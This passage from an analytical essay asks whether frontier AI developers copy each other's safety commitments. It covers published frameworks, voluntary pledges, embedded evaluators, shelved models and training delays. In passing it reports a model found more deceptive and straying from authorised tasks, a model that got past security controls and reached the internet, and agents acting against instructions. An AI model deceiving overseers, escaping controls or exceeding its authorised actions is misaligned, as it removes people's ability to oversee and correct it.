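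Rivals may copy a leader's loopholes as well as its promises. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024, and OpenAI added its own clause about careless competitors six months later. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI followed Anthropic, but it somewhat supports GovAI's concern that other companies would treat the 2026 revision as permission to weaken their own commitments.

### How well companies kept joint promises

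The Seoul commitments included a joint version of the pause pledge. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. However, each company set its own thresholds and faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Twenty companies eventually signed, but GovAI counted only 12 frameworks in early 2026, a year after the deadline. Publishing a document on time is one of the easiest promises to keep and to check. xAI said it would turn its February 2025 draft into a full policy within three months, but it took six. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but didn't publish details of its safety testing until weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

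In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can be disastrous. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the highest-scoring framework left out a good deal of what competitors' frameworks already included. This is evidence against a strong tendency to match the leader. But the scores cover only what companies wrote, and a company might act more or less carefully than its framework requires.

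An earlier set of promises had similar results. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including commitments on outside testing and the security of model weights. Sixteen companies had signed by the summer of 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On model weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

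A company that scored zero on security may have protected its weights well but kept its defences secret, so a rival could not have told which companies were careful.

Anthropic has since replaced some of its firm commitments with public goals that it grades itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of these goals on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method of finding weaknesses in its weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. When it set the goal, Anthropic had expressed moderate confidence in reaching it, so meeting it early is some evidence of competence and effort. But this doesn't show a rival how Anthropic would treat a goal that conflicted with winning the race.

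### The "Race to the Top"

The second part of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes a different way for a careful company to lead. In a "Race to the Top", the company shows that responsible practices are possible, and market forces push its competitors to adopt them. Competitors can copy the safety techniques it publishes, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry.

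Amodei's main example is hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to give X as their reason when they turn down other offers. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

In this theory, the leader's caution changes the follower's payoffs. At a risk of 0.3 in the race game, a follower gains 26.1 points by being Unsafe against a Safe leader. Suppose any developer visibly less careful than its rival loses recruits and customers worth 30 points. The follower would then do better by matching the leader. The leader would face the same loss if it broke its promise, so it would not need to bind itself.

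Recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, so under this theory visible practices should spread more easily than hidden ones. The record fits this reasonably well, since many companies published frameworks but few disclosed much about the security of their weights. The evidence for the hiring effect is weaker and consists mostly of Amodei's own experience. He does not say what X is, so outsiders cannot check which practices spread this way.

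There is also evidence that competitors sometimes exploit caution. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic's biological safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this strictness as a selling point against the company. Yet Anthropic also reports that some companies have matched the safeguards by introducing similar filters.

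Amodei argues that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, which can push the others harder to improve, but that it still works to some extent for companies behind. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. This is some cause for concern, because players in the race-game experiment sometimes became less careful when they fell behind.

A reputation for safety can also hurt a company when critics dispute it. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and some of them argue that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. If reputation affects hiring as much as Amodei believes, Anthropic should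 now be losing some candidates because of this criticism.

### What insiders think of slowing down alone

In June 2026, Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, but only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). In a post described in eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, the company argued that pausing alone would have limited impact and that a useful slowdown would need trusted oversight and clear rules for starting and ending it. The company wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider discussion that was missing (quoted in *What's Happening Now*).

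OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The two companies disagreed about who should organise a slowdown, but neither expected one company's restraint to achieve much.

The employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July also doubted that one company could slow down alone. Signatories with influence over the pace of development include Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

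People who choose to sign a statement may not represent their colleagues, and a company that doesn't want to slow down benefits if people believe no company can do so alone. Still, the signatories know the competitive pressure first-hand, and asking for help to slow the industry seems unlikely to serve their employers' commercial interests.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge would help if the race is a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each developer would still prefer to race. Schulman also hoped that laboratories would start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the US government.

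### From an essay to outside evaluators

In his first essay on pacing the frontier, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to one measure, embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. Berkowitz recorded that responses came the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 September, 10 a.m. | Amodei publishes the essay |
| 11 a.m. | Musk, whose company had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, writes "Dario is right" |
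| 12:30 p.m. | Altman agrees that developers need to pace the frontier |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, calls the direction correct but says the details need work |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord, which calls for outside auditors or evaluators |
| October | METR's staff start work inside Anthropic |
| November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors |

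The endorsements by Musk and Hassabis were cheap talk, since neither required a sacrifice or committed a company to a particular action. Altman went further by saying that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too. About two months later, after METR had begun work at Anthropic, OpenAI announced its agreements, whose terms were narrower than Altman's promise had suggested.

This is probably the clearest case of one frontier developer following another. Amodei proposed an unusual and specific measure, Anthropic went first, and OpenAI named the measure, promised to copy it and then partly did so. Anthropic's commitment was not binding, but OpenAI could see that METR had moved in, which was better evidence than a policy document.

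OpenAI could also follow Anthropic with little sacrifice. Hosting evaluators uses staff time and creates some risk of leaks, but it doesn't require a company to stop training or give up a release. In the race game, OpenAI could match this part of Anthropic's caution without giving up much chance of the prize. By November, OpenAI had another reason to act because it had signed the Accord.

### Delays that cost something

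A developer that holds back a finished model gives up more. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but gave only selected partners early access until June, when it released them with stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Constantin reported that Amodei believes the company probably sacrificed a significant part of a several-month lead. Amodei listed the decision among nine that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer.

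Rivals could observe that Anthropic was not selling Mythos, but nothing suggests that any of them waited as a result. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

OpenAI made a similar sacrifice in the autumn. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

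After OpenAI shelved its model, no competitor visibly held back a release in response. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google kept updating Gemini (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). This is weak evidence that nobody followed, because the companies had probably almost finished those models by the time OpenAI acted. A rival that wanted to match OpenAI's caution might have slowed its next training run, which would have been hard for outsiders to see.

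On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead.

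Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Rojas added that the pause was to last until the company's filters against misuse improved. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work. But it did not pause smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time.

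By Amodei's account, Anthropic delayed to meet a higher standard of safety, not in response to OpenAI's shelved model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends, so it was not binding. Amodei said the company might extend it if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. If investors were rewarding the delay, then losing six weeks of training was a smaller sacrifice than it appears, and a rival should treat it as weaker evidence of sincerity. But such a reward would also make it easier for other companies to do the same. The rise may have had another cause, because Anthropic had only recently gone public and rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated that weekend.

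The announcement also gives a rough measure of how much a leader will do alone. Amodei proposed that the law require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, which is less than a quarter of the delay it wants for everyone.

Altman and Brockman published their proposal for joint limits on the same day but did not match Anthropic's delay. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, though, after one of them got past security controls and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

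### Following a leader or reacting to the same events

By the beginning of September, both companies had already paused some training after their AI agents took real-world actions against instructions. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had announced its own pause and would ask METR to review its incidents. OpenAI could therefore count as the leader if the account starts in August, but Anthropic would if it starts on 12 September.

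The incidents are a simpler explanation for those early pauses than the July statement, though some people in the industry credited the statement. The pseudonymous commentator Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, was one of them. He asked whether the pauses were a success story for the statement, and hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything.

The agreement in September had several possible causes as well. Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two main reasons for writing, and urged every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. Congressional elections were less than two months away, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. The day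 before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said in an interview that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the companies had also been talking to each other for several weeks, so Altman may have known much of what Amodei was going to propose. If so, the two companies could have been announcing parts of a shared plan one after the other, rather than acting as leader and follower.

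Chinese developers are a partial comparison. They could read Amodei's essay, as Altman could, but they did not face the US elections or the same public pressure. Berkowitz found no similar moment of restraint in China. This suggests that domestic pressure did more than Amodei's example to produce the US agreement. However, Chinese companies were also behind in the race and may have had more reason to keep going.

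General pressure explains less well why OpenAI chose embedded evaluators. A frightened public might push a company toward some kind of caution, but it would be unlikely to ask for outside staff to work inside the company. The pressure probably made OpenAI look for a safety measure, and Anthropic's example gave it one to copy. Anthropic's 2023 policy seems to have provided a similar example for companies that needed a framework before the Paris summit.

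A cleaner test could come in January if Anthropic extends its training delay. If OpenAI or Google then postponed a comparable run without a new incident, law or government request to explain it, that would be better evidence than anything in the record so far that rivals respond to costly caution with caution of their own. An extended delay would also test a promise by Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's critics, who said in April that he would admit to being wrong if the company ever paused for a long time at a real cost to itself.
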